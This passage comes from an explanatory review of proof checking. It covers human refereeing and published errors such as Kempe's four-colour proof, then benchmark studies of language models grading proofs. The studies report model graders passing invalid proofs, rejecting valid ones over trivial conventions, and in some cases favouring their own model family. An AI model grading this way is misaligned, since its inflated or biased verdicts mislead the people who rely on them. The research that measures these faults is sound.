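Geist and colleagues also measured how closely referees agree. Mathematics journals seldom use two referees, so the study used one mathematics conference and seven conferences in theoretical computer science, where the main results are also theorems. The verdicts were accept, borderline and reject, and the researchers counted a one-step difference as half an agreement when calculating kappa. Kappa was 0.78 for the mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 for the others. It averaged 0.13 for two neuroscience journals and two information-science conferences.

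These figures are weak evidence of how well anyone checked the proofs. Referees may agree because they find the same papers interesting, and computer science conferences accept reports from referees who say they did not check the details. In a separate paper, Löwe himself concludes that agreement between peer reviewers cannot show whether mathematical knowledge is exceptionally secure.

### How far trust replaces checking

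Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would read a student's proof differently from a colleague's. One explained that he usually assumes an odd-looking step is nonsense if a student wrote it, but tries to make sense of it if a colleague did. He added that he would never finish grading if he gave every student the same benefit of the doubt.

Many referees check proofs by well-known authors less closely than proofs by unknown ones. One editor told Geist and colleagues that almost nothing needs checking when the author is well known, but that he insists on a full check of a good result by someone less known. Editors in Greiffenhagen's study defended this as a sensible use of scarce time, since the author is responsible for any mistake. Referees trust an author only in areas where the author has a record, and some authors are known for sloppy papers. In the survey of 54 referees, 39%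 said they are sometimes very confident in a submitted proof because they trust its author, and 41% disagreed.

Experiments on whether reputation changes the verdict itself have had mixed results. Weber and colleagues describe one in which 190 mathematicians rated how persuasive an argument was. Those who knew it came from a textbook by the eminent mathematician J. E. Littlewood rated it more than 17 points higher out of 100. But that argument was not a proof, and the effect disappeared when the mathematicians read deductive proofs, perhaps because those were simple enough to check. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, by contrast, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether the interviewer attributed them to a mathematician or an undergraduate. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since students have to show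 they know things a colleague can take for granted.

A referee who doesn't know the author has to rely on the text. The American Mathematical Society introduced double-blind refereeing at two of its journals in 2022. Organizers can have AI proofs refereed the same way.

### How often published proofs are wrong

The most quoted figure is that half of all published mathematics papers contain errors. Weber and colleagues cite it as Philip Davis's 1972 estimate, but Greiffenhagen quotes the original remark, in which Davis repeats what a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had told him "somewhat in jest". Lecat's 1935 catalogue of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians is stronger evidence, but it gives no error rate because it leaves out papers without errors.

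Joseph Grcar counted published corrections instead. As Weber and colleagues summarize his 2013 study, mathematics papers were not significantly less likely than papers in other disciplines to contain errors. This is surprising for a subject that relies on proof, but it depends on treating corrections as a measure of errors. A correction appears only if someone notices the error, the author or journal accepts that it is an error, and someone publishes a notice. Errors in papers that nobody uses will seldom be noticed.

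A count of corrections is a lower bound on the number of papers with errors, but not on the number with *fatal* errors, because many corrections may fix misprints or slips that leave the proof intact. Correction rates can also mislead when used to compare disciplines, because the share of flawed papers that get corrected may differ. Suppose that 4% of papers in one field and 2% in another contain an error worth correcting. If authors correct a quarter of these papers in the first field and half in the second, both fields have a correction rate of 1%. Researchers have also built a benchmark from arXiv papers that their authors later corrected, but it can't show how common errors are because its papers were chosen for having them.

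Individual cases show better how an error survives. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. He imagined a smallest map that needed a fifth color. Every map has a country with at most five neighbors, so he removed one such country, colored the rest with four colors and tried to put it back. Putting it back is difficult only if its neighbors already use all four colors.

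Suppose there are four neighbors, colored red, green, blue and yellow in that order around the country. Kempe followed the chain of red and blue countries starting from the red neighbor. If the chain does not reach the blue neighbor, swapping red and blue along it leaves no red neighbor, and the country can be red. If the chain reaches the blue neighbor, it separates the green neighbor from the yellow one, so a chain of green and yellow countries starting from the green neighbor can't reach the yellow neighbor. Swapping green and yellow along that chain frees green for the country.

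This part of the proof is correct. With five neighbors, Kempe sometimes had to make two swaps. Either would work alone, but the first can change the chain that the second depends on. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890, 11 years after publication, with a map on which the two swaps give neighboring countries the same color. Kempe's mistake was to repeat a step that had just worked, which is the sort of passage a reader finds plausible and skips. Heawood saved enough of the argument to prove that five colors suffice. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem in 1976, using a computer to check a very large number of cases.

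Mathematicians can also find an error by noticing that it leads to a false conclusion. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees was listening to a doctoral student explain the main result of a thesis at the blackboard when he realized that the result could not be true. The student had checked every computation, but the thesis relied on a published paper by someone else, which contained the mistake.

### Checking after publication

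Mathematicians reasonably answer worries about refereeing by pointing out that it is only the first check. Most of Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought serious mistakes were rare and that the community eventually finds those that matter. People discover them when they try to use a result or prove it another way, and often it is the author who does. Some mathematics prizes require a result to have been in print for two years, which gives others time to look for problems.

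An error in the proof also doesn't necessarily mean that the theorem is false. One interviewee found a serious mistake in his own paper at the galley-proof stage, after *Inventiones Mathematicae* had accepted it, and withdrew the paper. Someone else proved the result two years later. A new proof by a different method is the strongest check on a theorem after publication, because it doesn't repeat the old proof's mistakes.

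Seminars and further readers also help. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues that each expert who checks a proof and finds no error makes it less likely that the proof contains a substantial one, because experts with different backgrounds check in different ways. This is plausible, but experts, like olympiad judges, can miss the same errors. For example, specialists who all know that the difficulty is on page 37 may all skip page 50.

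Even a theorem cited in a hundred papers may have had very few independent checks. Geist and colleagues note that many mathematicians build on published results without reading the proofs. Weber and colleagues describe a survey of 118 research-active mathematicians in which 72% said they sometimes believe a proof is correct because a journal has published it.

Using a theorem also tests its statement more than its proof. A contradiction may eventually expose a false theorem, as it did for the doctoral student, but it can't expose a broken proof of a true one. Nobody could have refuted Kempe by finding a map that needs five colors, because no such map exists, so somebody had to examine his argument. People who formalize published proofs examine each argument systematically, and they find some errors that earlier readers missed.

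The claim that important errors come to light rests mostly on the testimony of editors and other experienced mathematicians, who can report only the errors that somebody found. Mistakes in leading journals become well-known stories, which Greiffenhagen takes as a sign that they are rare, but this is equally consistent with many mistakes that nobody has noticed. The claim that important errors come to light is most convincing for central results that many people have re-proved or studied closely, and least convincing for ordinary papers with one referee and few readers. To find out how many of these ordinary papers are wrong, researchers would have to pick some at random and pay experts to check every line. That would be expensive, since even an ordinary referee's report takes eight to ten hours and usually involves much less checking.

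## Errors that language models make when they grade proofs

Having experts check proofs line by line is expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. The basic model grader is an ordinary language model prompted with the problem, the proof, grading instructions, and sometimes a reference solution and a marking scheme. It returns an assessment and a verdict in a fixed format, so that a program can extract the verdict.

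Researchers give grading models different instructions. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, use a very simple prompt for IMO-GradingBench, their collection of 1,000 expert-graded solutions to olympiad-style problems. They ask the model for an analysis followed by one of four words: incorrect, partial, almost or correct. Kong and colleagues number the steps of each proof and ask for a detailed assessment, a list of faults and the number of the first faulty step. They count the proof as rejected if the list contains a substantive fault. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, first ask only for a mark between 0 and 1, then for the reasons. All three groups compared the models' verdicts with those of human experts on the same proofs.

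### A false step that a model accepted

Luong and colleagues publish an example that is short enough to follow in full. The problem is to show that x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt for any positive numbers that satisfy 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. A language model's solution cheerfully calls this a great problem and then argues roughly as follows:

> The arithmetic mean is at least the geometric mean, so x + y + z + t ≥ 4∜(xyzt). Substituting this into the given condition yields 8∜(xyzt) ≥ xyzt.

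The substitution is invalid. Twice the sum is at least 8∜(xyzt) and at least xyzt, but this doesn't tell us which of those two quantities is larger. For example, the numbers 100, 1, 1 and 1 satisfy the given condition, since 206 ≥ 100, but 8∜100 is only about 25, which is less than their product of 100.

The false inequality means that xyzt is at most 16, so an argument that relies on it omits every case with a larger product. Those cases need a different argument. The sum of the four squares is at least a quarter of the square of the sum, and the given condition makes the sum at least xyzt/2. The squares therefore add up to at least (xyzt)²/16, which is more than xyzt when xyzt exceeds 16.

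The human expert gave the solution 0 out of 7. At the same step, the model grader, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the substitution and its result without flagging an error. The paper prints only the beginning of the grader's report, not its final mark. The grader had a reference solution, a marking scheme and a warning about solutions that "pretend" to be correct. Luong and colleagues report that the grader often misses errors of this kind and tends to give marks that are too high.

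### Accepting invalid proofs

Researchers noticed this leniency early. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov and colleagues, March 2025) studied models' solutions to the 2025 USAMO, and Gonzalez and colleagues list it among the studies that found that model graders overestimate the quality of proofs.

Newer models have the same fault to very different degrees. Kong and colleagues measured it in July 2026 with VerifierBench, the part of AdvancedMathBench that contains the 888 annotated proofs. The table shows seven of the 11 models. The last two columns take the grader's reasons into account, as explained in the next subsection.

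| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejection score, with reasons | Balanced score, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 43.0 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 | 51.0 |
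| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0 | 47.9 |

If half the proofs in a batch were valid, only 61% of those that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted would be valid, compared with 75% for GPT-5.5.

The same models would probably do better on an ordinary batch of proofs. Kong and colleagues removed the easy cases by keeping only proofs on which a smaller model gave inconsistent verdicts over repeated gradings. They also treated a proof as invalid if it contained even a recoverable error, which lowers the graders' scores. In 11 of the 112 proofs that GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted, the mathematics was correct apart from a reference to the wrong earlier step, and few markers would fail a proof for that. Most of the errors it missed were more serious. Of the 112 proofs, 51 contained an unjustified leap, and another 14 left out a necessary case or derivation or stopped before the conclusion.

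The models may differ more in how strict they are than in how well they tell valid proofs from invalid ones. Signal detection theory gives a rough way to separate the two. It assumes that a grader gives each proof a hidden score and accepts every proof above a cut-off, so a stricter grader has a higher cut-off and rejects more proofs of both kinds. If the hidden scores of valid and invalid proofs follow bell curves of equal width, the two rates in the table determine the distance between the curves. This distance is about 1.4 standard deviations for GPT-5.5 and 1.5 for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By this measure, the three models distinguish the proofs about equally well, and GPT-5.5 is stricter. Small differences mean little because the bell curves are an assumption, but the older GPT-5.2 is clearly worse, at 0.8.

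Gonzalez and colleagues found similar leniency on 272 problems at upper-undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote proofs, seven models graded them, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking them. The experts gave a passing mark, 0.9 or more, to 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including about three quarters of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which matched the experts best across subjects, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed.

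DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' overall pass rate, at 72.2%, partly because its wrong passes and wrong fails offset each other. Its error rates imply that it wrongly passed about 13 of every 100 proofs and wrongly failed about 8.

The average marks show less inflation, and it depends on the subject:

| | Average mark, all subjects |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.830 |
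| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.855 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 0.878 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.901 |

In combinatorics, Llama's marks were 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen's were 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 below the experts. Part of this contrast arises because models wrote many bad proofs in combinatorics, and a lenient grader can inflate the mark of a bad proof but not of a perfect one.

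These graders had to give a mark before writing any reasons, which may have hurt models that don't reason before they answer. But Gonzalez and colleagues also tested graders that wrote an analysis first, and the analyses often described a serious flaw in a proof that the grader then passed.

IMO-GradingBench shows how hard it is to give the right mark to a single proof. Its solutions are spread roughly evenly over the four categories, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the right category for 54.0% of solutions, and the version of Gemini Deep Think that won gold at the 2025 IMO did so for 50.2%. Many errors were small, and Deep Think's marks were off by an average of 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 marks out of 7. Even a grader that always chose the right category would be off by 3.9%, because each category stands for a single mark.

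In the same paper, Luong and colleagues report correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 between the average marks that an automatic grader and human experts gave 14 models over 30 problems each. The automatic grader had reference solutions and marking schemes. Averaging cancels out many errors on individual proofs, so a model grader can rank models well and still be unreliable on any one proof.

Weak graders consistently err by accepting incorrect steps. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 graders on 1,860 expert-labeled steps from 200 model-written proofs, mostly for recent olympiad and Putnam problems. The weaker graders accepted almost every step. Llama 3.3 70B's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only 10% of the incorrect ones. Its balanced F1 was 18 out of 100, while GPT-5, the best grader, scored 86.

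In one of these proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials agree at a single point and then treated them as identical. That is a fatal error, since x² and x agree at 1 but are different polynomials. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step.

A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, does better on the same proofs. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave it the same prompt, and it found around 90% of the incorrect steps. But that figure pools eight attempts, and extra attempts also add false alarms.

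Some recent models give proofs too few marks. Ospanov and colleagues had four models grade 48 USAMO solutions with planted errors, and gave them a reference solution and a marking scheme for each one. On the 0-to-7 scale, Kimi-K2.5 marked 2.2 points too high on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 points and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked 0.7 points too low. None of the models they evaluated agreed with the experts as closely as the two human annotators agreed with each other.

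### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The last two columns of the first table use meta-verification to penalize a grader that rejects an invalid proof for the wrong reason. The model that Kong and colleagues use for this agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. For a proof with a fatal error, the grader scores:

- 1 for finding the first fatal error and any earlier recoverable ones, with no significant false complaints
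- 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing lesser ones or adding a few false complaints
- 0.5 for rejecting the proof without finding the fatal error
- 0 for accepting the proof.

The rejection score is the average credit over all invalid proofs, multiplied by 100. The balanced score is the harmonic mean of the rejection score and the corresponding score for valid proofs. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model, the balanced score is 2 × 78.1 × 55.8 / (78.1 + 55.8) = 65.1. Because it includes partial credit, this is not the percentage of proofs that the model graded correctly.

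GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs and scored 55.1, an average of about 0.75 per rejection. It could have reached that average by always finding the main fault but missing lesser ones, or by explaining half of its rejections perfectly and missing the main fault in the other half. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted far more invalid proofs but averaged about 0.92 per rejection, so it usually had the right reason when it rejected one. One would expect this pattern from a grader that rejects only the most obviously faulty proofs.

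### Skill at proving and skill at grading

The model that writes the best proofs is not always the best grader. Kong and colleagues tested 11 models on 31 advanced problems, mostly from doctoral-level material. The models wrote proofs and also graded 91 existing ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting had the top proving score, 62, but ranked eighth at grading. GLM-5.2 was the best grader, although it scored only 36 at proving.

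Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between proving and the balanced grading score was 0.21, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). With so few models, this is hard to distinguish from no relationship. The balanced score combines two opposite trends. Better provers were much better at rejecting invalid proofs (0.78) but tended to be worse at accepting valid ones (−0.49). Proving skill seems to help with finding errors, but stronger provers lose this advantage in the balanced score because they are too strict.

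A model can also overlook a kind of error that it rarely makes itself. Only one of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs had an incomplete argument as its main fault, but as a grader GPT-5.5 accepted 14 proofs with that fault.

Pandit and colleagues are more hopeful that checking is easier than proving. They asked three models to grade their own proofs, and on most problems, the share of steps each model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. However, this is easy to achieve. If 60% of a proof's steps are correct, a grader that accepts every step without reading it also judges 60% of them correctly. To do better, it only has to reject more bad steps than good ones.

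### Self-preference

A model might also grade its own proofs more generously than other models' proofs. A higher average mark for its own proofs can't establish this, because those proofs may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of model graders in general, therefore compares each mark with a trusted mark for the same answer. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) also subtracts the effect seen in unrelated graders.

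Suppose a model gives its own proofs 6 marks on average and other proofs 4, while experts give them 5 and 3.5. The model's proofs are better by the experts' marks, but the model overmarks them by 1 and the others by 0.5, which leaves a possible self-preference of 0.5. If unrelated graders also overmark this model's proofs by an extra 0.3, perhaps because its errors are hard to see, the possible self-preference falls to 0.2.

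Gonzalez and colleagues separate self-preference, a grader's bias toward proofs from its own model family, from general leniency. They predict each mark from the expert's mark, the grader's usual strictness, the proof and whether the grader and writer belong to the same family. On a scale from 0 to 1, being in the same family raised the mark by 0.033 for Gemini and lowered it by 0.014 for DeepSeek, 0.009 for GPT and 0.002 for Claude. These effects are small compared with Llama 4 Maverick's overall inflation of 0.106. No Llama or Qwen model wrote any of the proofs, so self-preference can't explain why the graders from those two families gave the highest marks.

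Gemini 3.0 Pro was the only grader that marked its own proofs and the only one that showed self-preference, though the effect was small. The others marked proofs by other models in their own families, such as Claude Opus 4.5 grading Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model is too few to show that self-preference depends on the grader and writer being the same model, but averaging over families could hide such an effect.

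Pandit and colleagues also compared models' verdicts on their own and others' proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own proofs but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It was also worst at catching errors in its own proofs. These results could reflect self-preference, but GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's errors may be unusually hard to spot.

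Outside mathematics, models differ in whether they favor their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 models favored their own answers, nine marked them down and three did neither to a significant degree. *PRIMEAPE* found a preference in most of its pairs of related graders and writers. These studies are weak evidence about how models grade proofs, because they cover tasks such as open-ended writing and explanation, where the grader has more freedom than in judging whether a step follows.

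### Confident style and the wording of the prompt

A proof full of formulas can look rigorous even when its logic is wrong. Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether proofs that used LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics, more densely received higher marks. The correlation was 0.17 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick, but −0.04 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which is not significantly different from zero.

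Even for Qwen, density accounts for only about 3% of the variation in marks. These correlations don't adjust for proof quality, so dense proofs might get higher marks because they are better. But GPT-5.2 Pro graded the same proofs more accurately and gave no extra credit for density, which counts against that explanation. A cleaner test would give graders the same argument in plain and in dense notation.

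Changing the instructions has mixed effects. Gonzalez and colleagues tried stricter criteria that penalized using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's grades and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had graded under the original criteria, so a model that followed the new ones closely should have agreed with them less, at least on proofs that used such theorems. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model mostly applied its own standard of rigor. Asking for only a pass or fail didn't stop the lenient graders from being too lenient either.

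Ospanov and colleagues compared three prompts on their 48 solutions. With a single attempt per solution, weighted kappa ranged from 0.52 to 0.64 across the prompts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 0.42 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of model mattered more. With the same prompt, kappa ranged from 0.20 for Kimi-K2.5 to 0.59 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a set this small, differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance.

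Changing what the prompt includes can reverse a grader's bias. On synthetic solutions, Qwen3.5-27B without its reasoning mode marked 3.4 points too low when the prompt contained only the problem and the solution to be graded. It marked 1.5 points too high when the prompt also contained a reference solution and marking scheme.

Graders' accuracy also depends on how they are asked to look for errors. Pandit and colleagues asked graders to find the first wrong step, either directly or by judging every step in turn. Judging every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 from 52 to 63 but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45 to 34. They suggest that this method makes a grader examine each step more closely, which helps only if the grader is good at judging steps. A prompt that works well with one model therefore needs testing again with another.

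### Rejecting valid proofs over trifles

The stricter graders make the opposite mistake and reject valid proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in VerifierBench, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. The model treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as real errors. In one of their examples, a grader rejected a valid stability argument because the argument used a standard linear approximation without repeating the routine derivation.

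The smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B wrongly rejected 17 valid proofs and accepted 251 invalid ones. It rejected five of the 17 valid proofs because they used one convention instead of an equivalent one. For example, it rejected a proof that built a family of sets from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both produce the same family.

The prompt may encourage some of this strictness. It includes instructions to note any plausible step that lacks justification and to "judge conservatively". A referee who noted such a step might still recommend the paper, but here a substantive complaint counts as a rejection if the grader lists it as a fault. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the low marks in complex analysis to different standards for what a proof may omit. The experts accepted implicit steps in standard integrals that some model graders required to be written out.

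Luong and colleagues describe a geometry solution that the expert marked 6 out of 7 and the model grader marked 0, although both identified the same fault. The solution used a method that neither the reference solution nor the marking scheme anticipated. Its key lemma was false as stated because it omitted the condition that a certain line segment must keep a fixed direction. With the condition added, the lemma follows at once, and the rest of the solution was complete. The expert treated the omission as a recoverable error, while the model grader classed the solution as fundamentally flawed because it relied on a false lemma.

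## What reference solutions and marking schemes add

A model grader that receives only a problem and a proof has to work out what a valid proof would need. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two common failures. The grader may repeat a false step and approve it, as with the inequality in the previous section, or it may fill a gap with its own argument and then not count the gap as a fault.

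A reference solution makes both mistakes easier to avoid, because the grader can compare the proof with it. If the reference spends half a page on a step that the proof covers with "clearly", that step needs a closer look. A marking scheme also assigns points to each part, and a model can write one from the reference solution.

### ProofBench and its marking schemes

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reference solutions and marking schemes each help. Its collection, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USAMO and the Putnam. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one solution per problem, for a total of 435. Five experts marked the solutions from 0 to 7, and the median mark was 1. More than one expert marked 41% of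 the solutions, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, listing what earns marks, what earns nothing and what loses marks. Experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and high-quality, and used them as a guide rather than a checklist.

One of the schemes is for Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO. The problem concerns a real polynomial P with no repeated roots and no root at zero, and a positive integer k smaller than its degree. The contestant has to prove that if every real factor of P of degree k has a zero coefficient, then P has a nonreal root.

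The case of a cubic with k = 2 is easy. If all three roots are real, the quadratic factors have the form (x + r)(x + s) = x² + (r + s)x + rs, and only the middle coefficient can be zero. If it were zero in all three factors, each pair of roots would add to zero, and two of the roots would be equal.

The general reference proof also starts from the assumption that all the roots are real, and uses k + 1 of them. Leaving out one root at a time gives k + 1 factors of degree k. Each factor has a zero among the k − 1 coefficients between its first and last, so two of the factors have a zero in the same place. Comparing these two shows that Q, the polynomial formed from their shared roots, has two neighboring coefficients equal to zero. A lemma rules this out for a polynomial whose roots are all real and distinct.

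| Part of the proof | Marks |
|---|---|
| Reducing the problem to k + 1 roots | 1 |
| Two factors have a zero in the same place | 2 |
| Q has two neighboring zero coefficients | 2 |
| Proof of the lemma | 2, or 1 if partial |

The scheme also caps the score at 5 for a solution with a flawed lemma and at 3 for one that stops after the second part.

Suppose a solution gets the first three parts right, for 5 marks. To prove the lemma, it differentiates Q until the two zero coefficients are the last two, which gives a repeated root at 0. It then derives a contradiction from the claim that "Q has no repeated roots, so its derivatives have none either". This is false in general. For example, x³ + 1 has three different roots, but its derivative, 3x², has a repeated root at 0. The rule holds when all the roots are real, because the derivative then has a root between each neighboring pair, but the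 solution omits this.

The proof of the lemma is partial, so it earns 1 mark and brings the total to 6. The cap for a flawed lemma then lowers the total to 5. Without the scheme, one grader might deduct one mark for an omitted condition, and another might fail the solution for relying on a false rule.

### How much each aid helps

Ma and colleagues had six models grade the solutions with no aid, with the reference solution, with the marking scheme, and with both. The table gives the average distance between the models' marks and the experts' marks, in points out of 7.

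| Grader | No aid | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Reference solutions and marking schemes both helped every model, and marking schemes helped more. Giving o3 both raised the share of solutions it graded within one point of the experts' grades from about half to 76.5%.

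Adding the reference to the scheme improved only o3, and that gain may have come from looser instructions rather than the reference. Graders with only the scheme had to follow it exactly, while those with both could treat the scheme as advice. When Ma and colleagues gave o3, o4-mini and Gemini both aids with strict instructions, none did better than with the scheme alone (o3's error was 1.10). A reference seems to add little once the grader has a scheme, presumably because the scheme already contains the main steps.

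Part of the scheme's advantage also comes from the test's design, because the experts had graded with the same schemes. With the reference alone, o3's error was 1.33. Adding a newly written scheme reduced it to 1.16 if Gemini wrote the scheme and 1.20 if o3 did, which is less than half the improvement from adding the experts' own scheme. Sharing the experts' scheme helps a grader divide up the marks as they did, which is a different skill from finding errors.

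The aids also help with finding errors. Without them, o3 overmarked the weakest proofs, those worth 0 to 2 points, by an average of 1.7 points. It gave full marks to one solution to a 2022 Putnam problem when it had neither aid, but with both it identified that a central inequality fails for some values and gave the solution a mark of 1. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 solutions whose marks changed most with the aids and found that 80% were polished proofs with fundamental errors.

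Some models can't use a reference solution and marking scheme effectively. Ospanov and colleagues found that grades from GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B matched the experts' grades less closely when the models had both. These models often failed to follow the reference and made up content instead.

### Valid proofs that take another route

A grader that compares too literally will mark down a valid proof because it differs from the reference. In the polynomial problem, a valid proof that didn't involve looking for two zeros in the same place would miss 2 marks. The geometry solution in the previous section, which the expert marked 6 and the model grader marked 0, also used an unexpected approach.

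Schemes written by models are prone to this. The experts who reviewed Gemini's schemes noticed that partial credit usually followed the steps of the official solution. For one problem from the USEMO, another American olympiad, the official scheme instead gave partial credit for proving a weaker bound, based on how strong the bound was. A model that has seen only one solution can't easily anticipate what other approaches would achieve.

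A model grader may defer to its reference solution even when the reference is wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested model graders with a deliberately false solution, and they gave some correct physics answers almost no marks because those answers differed from it. Competition references are rarely false, but a grader that rejects a correct answer for not matching could also reject a correct proof that takes an unfamiliar approach.

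The usual remedy is to add a rule to the prompt. Ma and colleagues tell the grader to match steps by their logical role and not to penalize different lemmas or a different order. The grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026), a project to train a small proof-writing model, likewise treats the reference as one sufficient proof among others. This flexibility made o3 more accurate, since it marked 0.3 points too low under strict instructions and almost exactly right under flexible ones. Gemini already marked 0.3 points too high under strict instructions, and flexible ones doubled that error.

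For a weaker grader, then, the instructions that produce the most accurate marks on average may also produce the least accurate marks on unusual proofs. Average error would barely reflect this, because fewer than 30% of each model's solutions earned 6 or 7, and presumably only some of those departed from the reference.

### Choosing the best of 16 proofs

Ma and colleagues combined their best settings into a grader called ProofGrader. It runs o3 five times with both aids and flexible instructions and takes the median mark, which lowers the average error slightly, to 0.93. Its mark was more than one point too high on 10.8% of solutions and more than one point too low on 12.2%. Some of the overmarked solutions had sections and lemmas that mirrored the scheme, but their central claim was false. In some of the undermarked ones, ProofGrader penalized a failed attempt that came before a valid proof.

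A grader can also help pick the best of several attempts. In a test of this, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. For each problem, ProofGrader picked the proof it had marked highest. By the experts' marks, its picks averaged 4.14 out of 7, while those of a yes-or-no grader, also based on o3, averaged 2.48. Always picking the proof that the experts marked highest would have given an average of 4.62.

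The yes-or-no grader therefore fell 4.62 − 2.48 = 2.14 points short of the best possible choice. ProofGrader did 4.14 − 2.48 = 1.66 points better, closing 1.66 / 2.14 = 78% of the gap. The 78% measures points gained, not the share of picks that were valid. A valid pick was possible on only 14 of the 29 problems, because the others had no proof that the experts marked 6 or 7.

A yes-or-no grader is at a disadvantage here because it can't rank two proofs that it accepts, or two that it rejects. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, used the same 464 proofs with two other models and averaged 32 judgments of each proof. Marks from 0 to 7 were then not consistently better than yes-or-no verdicts for finding a valid proof, although the proofs selected with them still had higher average marks.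 The averaging probably explains the difference, since the sum of 32 yes-or-no verdicts can take 33 values, which makes ties far less common.

Mahdavi and colleagues also found that adding a reference solution or marking scheme did not improve the choice. With 29 problems, one different choice changes the success rate by 3.4 percentage points, so neither study is conclusive.

### Why partial credit needs more than one step

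*RefGrader* shows more clearly what the aids are good for. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade two sets of solutions. The first has 90 solutions that Gemini wrote to problems from the IMO Shortlist, the pool from which the contest's problems come. Experts marked the solutions from 1 to 4. The second set comes from 385 solutions by 12 models to 2025 IMO and USAMO problems, which MathArena's judges had marked from 0 to 7. Most of the 385 scored zero, so the researchers kept only about one zero in seven.

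In single-step grading, Gemini read the problem and solution, looked for errors and gave a mark, without a reference. It separated complete solutions from the rest quite well. But after conversion to a common scale, its marks were off by an average of 2.3 points for the MathArena solutions and 1.8 for the Shortlist ones. Giving every solution the average mark would have produced smaller average errors of 1.9 and 1.7 points.

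A grader can show that a proof is incomplete by finding one unfilled gap, but to choose between 2 marks and 4, it has to know how much work remains in the solution's approach. The grader may not be able to complete that approach even if it can solve the problem another way. Gemini almost never gave less than 3, so its marks could not reliably separate solutions with some progress from those with none.

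The full version of RefGrader has five steps, each a separate request to the model:

1. Sort reference solutions from an online problem-solving forum into groups by approach.
2. Find the group most similar to the solution being graded.
3. Break that reference into its main ideas and the smaller steps under each.
4. Divide seven marks among them to make a marking scheme.
5. Look for errors, both directly and as contradictions of the reference, and apply the scheme.

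The second step reduces the matching risk if someone has posted a solution that uses the same approach. The first, third and fourth steps don't depend on the solution under review, so their results can be reused for many solutions.

| Method | MathArena: weighted kappa | MathArena: error | Shortlist: weighted kappa | Shortlist: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
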